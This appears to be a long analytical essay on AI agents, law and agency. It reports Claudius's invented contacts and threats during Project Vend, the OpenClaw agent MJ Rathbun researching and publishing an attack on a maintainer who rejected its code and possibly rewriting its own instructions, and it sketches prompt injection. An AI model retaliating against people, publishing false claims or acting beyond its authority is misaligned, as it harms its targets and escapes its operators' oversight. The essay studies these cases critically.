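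Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract, such as a purchase, even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act calls these programs "electronic agents", which is confusing because its drafters thought of them as tools whose users are responsible for the results.

This can leave a user worse off than the collector. If the auctioneer had known about the $500 limit, the collector could have refused to pay $700, because her assistant would have had neither kind of authority. A program has no legal authority in the first place, so its user can't argue that it exceeded its authority and may have to accept what it orders. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly.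 It is much less clear that this helps someone whose own program makes the mistake, though ordinary contract rules might.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an early ruling on a company's liability for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused him the refund because its policy did not allow such applications once travel was completed. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where it argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had been negligent,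 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but the Ninth Circuit later took a similar view of software. In another case from 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, to sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The judge was interpreting anti-discrimination laws, so her reasoning may not apply to shopping. If it did, Perplexity itself could be the shopper's agent, and the shopper could hold the company to a duty of loyalty.

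### One purchase from instruction to payment

Imagine that a Comet user asks for a good electric kettle for under $40, to arrive by Friday.

1. *Instruction.* She has settled the product, the price limit and the date. She has left the brand, the size and the meaning of "good" to the agent.
2. *Search.* The Assistant opens Amazon in her browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which tell it what to search for and which results to open. This already takes some discretion, because it will never consider the kettles it skips.
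3. *Choice.* It picks a kettle for $36 with good reviews. This is where it has the most discretion, because several other kettles would also have met her request.
4. *Checkout.* Delivery by Friday costs another $7, or nothing if she starts a trial membership that later charges a monthly fee. The first option takes the total to $43, and the second commits her to something she never mentioned. A human assistant would probably ring her before exceeding his authority in either way.
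5. *Payment.* The Assistant places the order with the card saved in her account. If it does not identify itself, Amazon has no particular reason to ask whether she approved the extra charge.

An agent could serve someone other than the user when it searches for and chooses a product. Sellers pay for prominent places on the page, and an agent that favours the first results would serve those sellers. A developer could also take commissions from shops and steer its users towards them, as the disloyal assistant might with the clock. Kaba's letter says that Comet may not find a customer the best price or delivery method, and that it does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. These are reasonable worries, though a company that sells advertising on the same pages is not a neutral judge of what serves the customer.

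An outsider can even take over the agent with a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Unlike a bribed human assistant, who knows whose wishes he is following, an AI agent may fail to distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's, because it receives both as text in its record. The usual remedies for a disloyal agent, punishment and damages, would not help here.

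### When agents bargain for people

How well AI agents represent people can partly be tested by experiment. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which copies of Claude bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with anyone.

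Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants did not know which run would count, or that the models differed. In the run that counted, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

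People with Opus did better in the mixed runs, making about two more deals each. Across all four runs, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which is a lot in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold one person's broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

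The participants do not seem to have noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 17 would have preferred the Opus run about one time in six.

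The ranking is a weak test of whether people can tell when an agent represents them badly, because the runs produced different sets of goods. Someone might sensibly prefer the Haiku run because it got her the lamp she wanted, even at a worse price. The fairness scores are more worrying. In a real market, a customer would see only one outcome and wouldn't know that another agent would have sold the same bike for $27 more.

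People who hire human representatives have this problem too. Someone selling a house cannot know what price a better estate agent would have got. But she can ask about the agent's record, compare commissions and complain to a regulator, whereas Anthropic's volunteers did not know that there were two kinds of agent.

Their instructions also had less effect than one might expect. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic adjusted for these sellers' higher initial asking prices. Agents could follow instructions about style very closely, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its user had requested. Control in the legal sense requires only that the principal can give instructions. These participants could no longer do so once the bargaining began, and one agent bought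 its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The experiment was small, the volunteers worked for the company that made the agents, and nobody was trying to cheat them. The price differences are still good evidence that agent quality matters, because volunteers were randomly assigned a model in the mixed runs.

### Whose action it is

When a solicitor signs a lease for a client who is abroad, the client becomes the tenant. The law attributes the signing to her because she authorised it. But the signing is still the solicitor's own act, and he may have to answer for it if he signs the wrong lease.

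The first half of this also applies to the kettle. The user asked for the purchase, so it is hers and she has to pay. Whether the agent also did something is harder to say, and the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool does not settle it. Roman law classed enslaved people as property, yet they obviously acted when they ran businesses and made contracts for their owners.

Davidson's account could explain the purchase without crediting the shopping agent with any action. The man who flipped the switch also alerted a prowler he knew nothing about. Perhaps the user likewise performed one action, typing a request, and unknowingly bought this particular kettle by doing so. This explanation is convincing for a standing order that sends her the same coffee every month, because she chose the coffee.

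The Assistant chose the kettle for the user, and its choice depended on what she asked for. If she had wanted a quiet kettle, it would probably have picked another one. A critic could compare the Assistant to a die that someone rolls to pick a restaurant, since the die also settles the choice and nobody thinks it acts. But the die would land the same way whatever food that person wanted.

Delegated action therefore seems to belong to both the user and the agent. The purchase is the user's, and the selection is the agent's, at least in the weak sense that it was left for the agent to settle. A human representative selects in a fuller sense, because he can also be loyal or disloyal and can owe the person he represents money for a mistake.

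Even so, a person can own a purchase without knowing, as it is made, what is being bought. A participant in Project Deal called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anscombe's shopper knows what he is buying without watching himself, but Mikaela had to find out from the record, much as the detective finds out by watching the shopper.

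## Project Vend and whether an agent needs a stake of its own

A human assistant may lose money if he bids too much for a clock, or lose his job if he takes bribes, but a shopping agent has no money or job to lose. Some biologists and philosophers think nothing can act unless it has a stake in what happens, as every living thing has in its own survival. In 2025 Anthropic seemed to give a version of Claude such a stake when it put the model in charge of a small shop and told it that it would go bankrupt if its money ran out.

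### A month as a shopkeeper

Anthropic ran the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. For about a month Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers. Claudius was told that it owned the business and should make a profit. Its instructions also included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

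Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the office Slack. It could also send emails to order stock and to hire Andon Labs staff by the hour to fill the fridge. The emails never left the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius kept notes on information such as its balance and expected cash flow.

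Claudius lost money running the shop. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which it priced below what it had paid. That caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost $15 online. Employees also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. One of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

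The oddest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius said it had discussed restocking with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, a person who did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

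Claudius eventually noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security at which it learned that somebody had made it believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered.

### Bigger shops

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months after that. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most useful changes. The business mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, and it expanded to New York and London.

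Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes messaged each other for hours at night about "eternal transcendence". Claudius also remained gullible. After a muddled vote on a name for Cash, it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the real chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, they got it to give away its entire stock and the machine went bankrupt.

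In 2026 Andon Labs put another Claude agent, Luna, in charge of Andon Market, a proper shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. By late April the shop had lost $13,000, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In September an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

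### What a living thing has at stake

The biological view of agency grew partly out of dissatisfaction with the definitions in computing. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued in 2009 that many of these "rely on additional undefined terms" such as sensing, action and goal, as Miehling and colleagues note. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, quote their alternative, on which an agent is a system "doing something by itself according to its own goals or norms" in a particular environment. This requires three things, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar has:

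1. *Individuality.* The system itself maintains what separates it from its surroundings. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, so no observer has to decide where it ends.
2. *Being the source of its interactions.* The bacterium swims towards the sugar, whereas a current would merely carry it there.
3. *Norms of its own.* Its behaviour can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system. Swimming away from the sugar is a mistake because the bacterium needs sugar to live, whatever anyone watching it may want.

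The bacterium has norms because its existence is *precarious*. Its parts constantly break down, and it needs a steady supply of energy and materials to replace them. If it stops acting, it dies and soon ceases to exist. A pebble doesn't have to do anything to remain a pebble, so nothing is good or bad for it.

A candle flame also needs fuel, but it does nothing to find more wax. The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein add that a flame can arise spontaneously, while every organism comes from an earlier one. They conclude that only cells are capable of even minimal agency, and that viruses, which depend on a host cell to reproduce, merely look like agents.

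### The shopkeeper against the three conditions

Claudius does worst on individuality. Anthropic decided what counted as Claudius, and it kept the name when it replaced the model twice and added machines on another continent. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why it had many of the same blind spots. Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs's businesses has a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Luna's boundaries are therefore also unclear, because nothing about the system itself determines whether "Luna" means the lead agent alone or the lead agent and its sub-agents.

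Claudius's claim about wearing a blue blazer is weaker evidence than it seems that Claudius was not an individual. A man who believes he is made of glass is wrong about his body, but he is still an individual. A stronger reason for doubt is that almost nothing Claudius did kept it in existence. Its notes may be an exception, because they carried the business over from one day to the next. Claudius also stopped claiming to be a person soon after writing down an invented meeting with security, so that note may even have worked as a kind of repair, though nobody knows whether it made the difference.

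The shopkeepers do much better on the requirement that an agent be the source of its interactions. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* rates a video recommender as low to moderate on autonomy, partly because it acts only when a user prompts it. Claudius, by contrast, looked for suppliers and advertised a pre-order service. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck.

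How fully the shopkeepers meet this condition depends on how much control people keep. Even in the second phase, Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything. Felix, a clerk at Andon Market, said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Soto and Sonnenschein also expect an agent to impose its own norms on its surroundings, as an animal does when it eats another. But Claudius's customers imposed their norms on it, and it gave some of them tungsten for free.

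Claudius's instructions set the norm of making a profit, but it was not very good at following them. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful had made them behave like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That tendency persisted through several changes of model and instructions, so it seems to have been more Claudius's own than the profit target was, although Anthropic was responsible for both.

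Luna went further and wrote rules for its staff. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder before it acted. The policy affected what Luna did only when the text was in its context, whereas a bacterium cannot forget that it needs sugar, because the need is part of its chemistry.

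Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's actions had succeeded. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the baristas judged the purchases of an agent called Mona. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and the staff began displaying its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Luna, however, judged its own work, telling The New York Times that its "mix of technology and warmth" was going down well when the shop had lost $13,000. That might be a sign that Luna had a standard of its own, but shops generally make similar claims to newspapers.

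### Whether the balance mattered to Claudius

A bacterium dies when it runs out of energy, but if Claudius had run out of money, Anthropic would have decided what happened next. Anthropic paid for the computing regardless of what the shop earned, and the same model was answering people all over the world who had no connection to the shop. The *Journal*'s reporters did bankrupt the business, and a few months later Andon Labs gave another Claude agent $100,000. A falling balance no more threatened Claudius than a losing position threatens a chess program, though it could influence what Claudius did, since the balance was in the notes and the instructions said to keep it above zero.

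Claudius's poor handling of money doesn't show that it had no stake of its own, since people who gamble away their rent have plenty at stake. A human shopkeeper usually survives bankruptcy, as Claudius would, but she needs money for food and somewhere to live, and she would need these even if she had never opened a shop. Claudius had no needs like these, so it didn't acquire a stake when it began to make a profit.

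Luna's survival does not depend on the shop's success either. Andon Market's website calls Luna the "Owner", but Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives Luna's estimate that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk, paid $22 an hour for opening hours that average eight a day, costs another $176. That leaves about $75 for everything else, so the estimate probably excludes most of the cost of running Luna.

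Suppose Andon Labs made the shop pay for Luna's computing and switched Luna off when the account was empty. Luna would then be like the candle flame, which depends on its wax but can't conserve it. To have a stake of its own, Luna would also have to be able to see the bill and reduce it, perhaps by using a cheaper model or keeping shorter records. A night of messages about eternal transcendence would then use up money that the agents needed to keep running. Being switched off would also have to be permanent. Andon Labs could now save Luna's notes and restart it a year later, but nobody can revive a mouse that has starved.

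Andon Labs could make all these changes without altering the model. This is awkward for the view that a system must be precarious to act, which implies that if two copies of Luna ordered the same candles after generating the same reasons, only the copy that paid for its own computing would have acted. Paying its own way might give Luna something to lose, but it is less plausible that this would turn Luna's behaviour into action.

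Even the claim about having something to lose is open to dispute. A biologist could reply that Luna would only be buying its computing, while an organism makes its own body out of what it eats, and that Andon Labs could cancel the arrangement at any time. The first objection seems stronger, because the second would also apply to a patient on a ventilator, who depends on other people's decisions but still has his life at stake.

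One practical reason not to give a very capable model a stake of its own is that it might try to acquire resources without human oversight. Anthropic warns that more intelligent and autonomous AI systems may have reason to do this, and an agent that needed an income to keep running would have an obvious reason.

### Goals inside other people's goals

A related argument is that AI systems have no goals of their own. Claudius set itself smaller goals, such as finding someone who sold Dutch chocolate milk, but these made sense only because of human aims. Anthropic had told it to make a profit, and wanted the profit mainly to find out what the model could do.

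The same is true of Luna. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the premises, but Luna's instructions were to run a shop. Andon Labs' founders aren't relying on the shop to succeed, and one of them, Lukas Petersson, has said that the parts that don't work are fine because they show how far away full automation is, according to Observer. In the terms that Miehling and colleagues use, both agents had a good deal of autonomy over means and very little over ends. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that when a machine appears to have agency, that agency belongs to the people who made it.

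One reply, which Sebo made at the May symposium, is that human aims also come from somewhere else. Nobody chooses to like sugar or fear heights, and upbringing shapes many of our other aims. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an aim can't be yours if it came from outside you. But critics can ask what keeps the aim in place now. A woman whose parents pushed her into playing the piano may keep playing long after they die, whereas Claudius would presumably have switched to selling umbrellas if Anthropic had told it to. Claudius's eagerness to please is a better candidate for an aim of its own, since Anthropic had to keep adjusting its instructions to restrain that eagerness.

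Employees also spend their days on other people's aims. Felix sells board games and soap dispensers that he didn't choose, but he is also working for himself, and he uses his own judgement about how to do the job. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes, he sometimes disregards Luna's requests to look at things in the back room, since nobody would then be watching the shop. But his sales need not all depend on some aim of his own. If he forgot one afternoon why he had wanted the job and went on serving customers out of habit, he would still be selling them things. So it seems possible to act entirely on other people's aims, at least for a while. It is harder to say whether something could do so for its whole existence, and Felix's example doesn't show this, because he had a life before he took the job.

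The most direct reply is that agency doesn't require life, as Floridi's multiple realisability thesis implies. Soto and Sonnenschein disagree. They argue that people can make a hammer out of various materials, and software can run on different computers, but an organism's functions depend on its particular molecules. They think agency probably does too. In nature only living things have agency, but that is weak evidence about what people could build. Before aircraft, everything that flew under its own power was alive, but flight turned out not to need feathers or muscle.

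A defender of the biological view could say that flight is easy to recognise from the outside, but having something to lose is not. That is a fair point, so a more competent shopkeeper would not settle the matter. But none of the three conditions from 2009 mentions cells. A machine that built and repaired itself, and had to keep doing so to survive, might meet them all without being alive in the usual sense.

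A system with nothing at stake can still work against people who have a lot to lose. Crook points out that a video recommender does nothing to maintain the physical conditions for its own existence, yet it pursues its objective of more viewing time very effectively. Its users can end up watching far more than they think is good for them. He argues that they are at greater risk because the recommender lacks the features by which we usually recognise an agent, such as a body and movement of its own, so they don't realise they are dealing with something they have to resist.

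## The OpenClaw blog attack and who answers for what an agent does

When someone publishes an unfair attack on you, you can ask them to justify it, demand an apology or take them to court. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its work. Shambaugh knew an agent had written the attack, but not who was running it.

### What happened

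Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Outsiders propose changes to the code, and the maintainers decide which to accept. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprints, Shambaugh explains that AI tools had brought in a surge of poor proposals. Matplotlib therefore began to require that any new contribution involve a human who understood the changes.

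The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. It proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster, in response to a request that the maintainers had labelled a good first task. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the maintainers had reserved the task for human newcomers.

On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, the agent also complained that its change made the code 36% faster, while one of Shambaugh's own had produced only a 25% speedup.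 Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as fact.

The agent then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder". In a second post, it listed the lessons it had learned, including "Fight back".

Soon afterwards the agent published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026; copy on the Longterm Wiki). It wrote that it had crossed a line and should have asked for an explanation. It left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

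### What only the operator knows

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh quotes their statement at length in a later part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which is also in the AI Incident Database. The operator called the project a "social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to keep a blog, so that they could read about its work without getting messages from it. When it reported someone's comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not order the attack or read it before it appeared, and that afterwards they told the agent only to act more professionally.

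Some of this is open to checking and some of it isn't:

| Question | Public evidence | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent publish? | The proposed code, the comments and the blog posts | Nothing |
| Was software doing the work? | Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack 8 hours in | That nobody steered it during those hours |
| Who decided on the attack? | Only indirect signs, such as how quickly the research and the posts followed one another | That the operator did not |
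| What were the standing instructions? | A nearly complete copy that the agent also posted | That the text is genuine |

The activity data come from the forensics part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog. They are good evidence that an agent was running, but the operator could have sent it messages at any time in those 59 hours. The two matching copies of the instructions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog.

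Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are the estimates of one well-informed person, who was also the target. Willison (2026), in his note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is trivial.

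The standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. Rathbun's file included "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being an asshole. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. The operator may have written a combative character and then neglected it, or the agent may have gradually made itself combative. Shambaugh thinks a mixture of the two is most likely.

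### An accusation, or the text of one

Blaming someone must take more than producing the words, since a parrot that has learned to call visitors thieves doesn't blame them for anything. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes. *Freedom and Resentment*, the 1962 lecture by P. F. Strawson that started much of the modern discussion, connected blame with attitudes such as resentment, which people feel towards those who show them ill will. If blame requires resentment, there is no good evidence that the agent blamed Shambaugh. Its post sounds resentful, but language models learn from human writing, which contains many complaints by people whose work was rejected.

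Other philosophers treat blame as a kind of protest, in which the blamer tells someone that he has done wrong and demands a response. Rathbun comes closer to blaming in this sense. It named its target, gave grounds, put the link where he would see it and demanded that he change his ways. It also changed course after people objected, which the parrot would not do.

But someone who makes a protest has to defend it or take it back if the charge turns out to be false. The agent seemed to take its charge back, but the attack stayed online beside the apology. The agent also promised in the apology to read projects' policies before contributing. That promise would have no more effect than the forgotten "Phase B" comment in the Bun rewrite unless it was saved in a file that the agent read in later sessions. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by Rathbun, though this might only be because nobody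 provoked it again.

The agent seems to have accused Shambaugh, since it published an accusation against him. Whether it also *blamed* him depends on whether there was any attitude behind the words. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little to the victim. He compares the agent to a burglar, who is just as much of a problem if he is only trying out a life of crime. He is right about the harm, since an employer who found the post might believe it whoever or whatever wrote it. But the difference may sometimes matter, because a person who resents you may go on resenting you after you change her instructions.

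### Reading intention from conduct

Courts can't observe intentions directly, so they usually infer them from what a person said and did. By that method, the attack looks deliberate. The agent evidently aimed to get maintainers to accept code from AI systems, and it collected material that served this aim while leaving out context that didn't. In its second post, it also remarked that blog posts create a permanent record, so it had at least represented the lasting effect of its actions.

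Two other explanations fit the same conduct. If the operator directed the attack, the intention was the operator's, and the agent carried it out. Or the agent may have been acting out a familiar story in which a brilliant outsider exposes a petty official. SOUL.md described the agent as a programming god who must not back down, and Shambaugh fit the role of the official once he refused its request. This second explanation resembles Shanahan's view of chatbots as role-players, and it would explain why the post attributed so many motives to a man who had closed a routine request.

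Deleting "Don't stand down" and rerunning the agent might help to decide between these explanations. The same check could test the reasons in an AI agent's notes. Outsiders can't run it here, because the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and not the text that the model received. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model wrote the post.

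### Agency as a licence from other people

Timaite and Castelle, who trace agency to social interactions, would regard this search for something inside the machine as a mistake. They treat agency as a status inseparable from accountability. They build on work by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that researchers stop asking what agency "really" is and instead study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that must account for its actions. Anicker and his colleagues call this process the social licensing of agency.

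The idea draws on evidence about how people talk and behave. In one study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some chatbot users described the chatbot as having the qualities of an agent, while others did not. Anthropologists have found that the grammar of some languages, including Samoan, gives clues about whom a speaker regards as the agent. An English speaker can say "a post was published" without indicating who published it.

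People treated Rathbun inconsistently. Matplotlib refused to treat it as a contributor, but Shambaugh replied to it, mostly for the benefit of future agents that might read the page. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists MJ Rathbun both as one of the AI systems involved and, along with an unknown person, as one of the alleged deployers. On the licensing view, Rathbun was an agent for some of these people and for some purposes, and there need not be a further fact about who was right.

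The rival view is that whether a system has agency doesn't depend on whether anyone grants it. Shambaugh's odds are a good argument for this view. He gives a 75% chance that the agent acted by itself, which is an estimate of what happened on a particular night. If no human wrote the post, onlookers could not change that by later agreeing that one did.

Timaite and Castelle could reply that what produced the text is a matter of fact, but whether producing it makes something an agent is a social matter. This reply would concede a good deal to the rival view. The facts about how the text was produced include whether the system chose its own target and means, and making such choices is much of what defenders of that view call agency.

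The comparison with a licence also weakens Timaite and Castelle's argument here. The state normally tests whether people can drive before it grants them a licence, and the licence doesn't give them that ability. Someone without a licence who takes a car onto the motorway is still driving. A licence to act likewise seems to presuppose some ability to act. Their case about accountability is stronger, because being accountable involves other people who expect an explanation and can do something if none comes.

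### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody was properly responsible. He started from the ordinary principle that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The principle works well for a lawnmower. If the owner steers it through a flowerbed, the damage is her fault, and if the blade flies off because of a bad design, the damage is the manufacturer's fault.

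A machine that keeps learning while people use it no longer follows only the rules its makers gave it. Neither its makers nor the person using it can predict what it will do. It would be unfair to blame them for what they could not foresee or control, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be blamed. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he did not consider giving them up realistic.

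Rathbun fits his description best if it rewrote its own SOUL.md. The models' parameters presumably stayed the same, but the agent's rules of behavior would have changed during use without anyone choosing the change. None of the companies behind the models had a complete view of what the agent was doing, because the operator had split its work among them. OpenClaw's developers had never heard of Shambaugh's refusal. The operator says the attack was a surprise.

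Even so, the gap is narrower than it looks. The operator could have foreseen that an agent with a blog, internet access and permission to answer as it liked might abuse somebody, even without foreseeing this particular post. They were also partly responsible for their own ignorance, because they had told the agent not to ask before replying. After the post was out and the complaints had reached them, they kept the agent running for six more days and have not explained why.

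Shambaugh's main obstacle was that he couldn't find out who the operator was. He accepts that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but says that in practice it is impossible to discover whose computer it runs on. An AI system also produced false statements about him in a second case, but there he could name the person who had used it. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site retracted the article, and readers knew whom to complain to.

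### What dog owners answer for

Dogs also act in ways that nobody planned and can't pay for the damage, and the law has dealt with them for centuries. Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner of a dog known to be dangerous is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful she was. The owner of any other dog is liable only if she was careless. Many American states have since made owners liable for bites whether or not the dog was known to be dangerous.

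Lawmakers could sort AI agents in a similar way, by what the operator knows about an agent's tendencies. Until 11 February, Rathbun was like a dog that had never bitten anyone, as far as is known, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory. Under the traditional rule, the operator's liability would therefore depend on whether they had been careless. They had kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their own personal data but did not protect other people from the agent. Any second attack would have fallen under the stricter rule, because by then the operator knew what the agent could do.

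That rule might cover even the first attack because of SOUL.md. An owner who trains a dog to stand its ground can hardly claim to be surprised when it does. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down" in the file, that looks a little like training the dog, although the line is mild compared with what people usually do to get a model to misbehave. If the agent added the line itself, the operator is more at fault for never checking the file.

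The comparison with a dog is less helpful in other respects. A dog's temper is fairly stable, so years without a bite are some evidence that it is safe. An agent's clean record should count for less, because one edit or a change of model could alter its character overnight. A bite is also plainly an injury, but a court would have to separate the false statements of fact in the agent's post from its opinions, and "insecurity, plain and simple" may well be an opinion.

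### Whether the word "agent" lets people off

Timaite and Castelle's worry about companies shifting blame onto their models applies to individuals too. The operator's statement includes the words "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided". In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist writing about this episode calls such excuses "responsibility laundering" and fears that giving AI systems legal personality would make these excuses official. He argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot bear punishment or repair what it has done.

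The agent defended its operator in a comment quoted on The Shamblog. It wrote that a boss can dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But an operator can also switch the agent off. The agent also claimed that a boss who objects only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems the wrong way round. Shambaugh advises against reading much into the comment, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

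However, calling something an agent doesn't justify these excuses. Employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees are agents. The law can make a dog's owner pay when the dog bites a postman, even though the dog did the biting. Calling Rathbun a tool would not have stopped its operator from making excuses either, because people also blame their tools. If anything, the more a system can choose its own targets, the more care we should expect from the person who deploys it.

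Responsibility can also go to people without anyone first settling what the system is. The bioethicist proposes a scheme called "authorized agency", which has four parts:

1. An *authority envelope* sets out what the agent may do, to whom, and when it must stop and ask. Rathbun's could have allowed it to propose code and forbidden posts about named people.
2. A *human-of-record* is a publicly named person who authorised the envelope and answers for the agent even when it goes beyond it.
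3. *Interrupt authority* is that person's absolute right to pause the agent or disable it. Rathbun's operator seems to have had this power and left it unused for days.
4. An *answerability chain* allows others to trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

None of this requires a court to decide whether Rathbun resented Shambaugh or meant to hurt him. The second and fourth parts would have helped Shambaugh most, because they would have given him a name on the first day.

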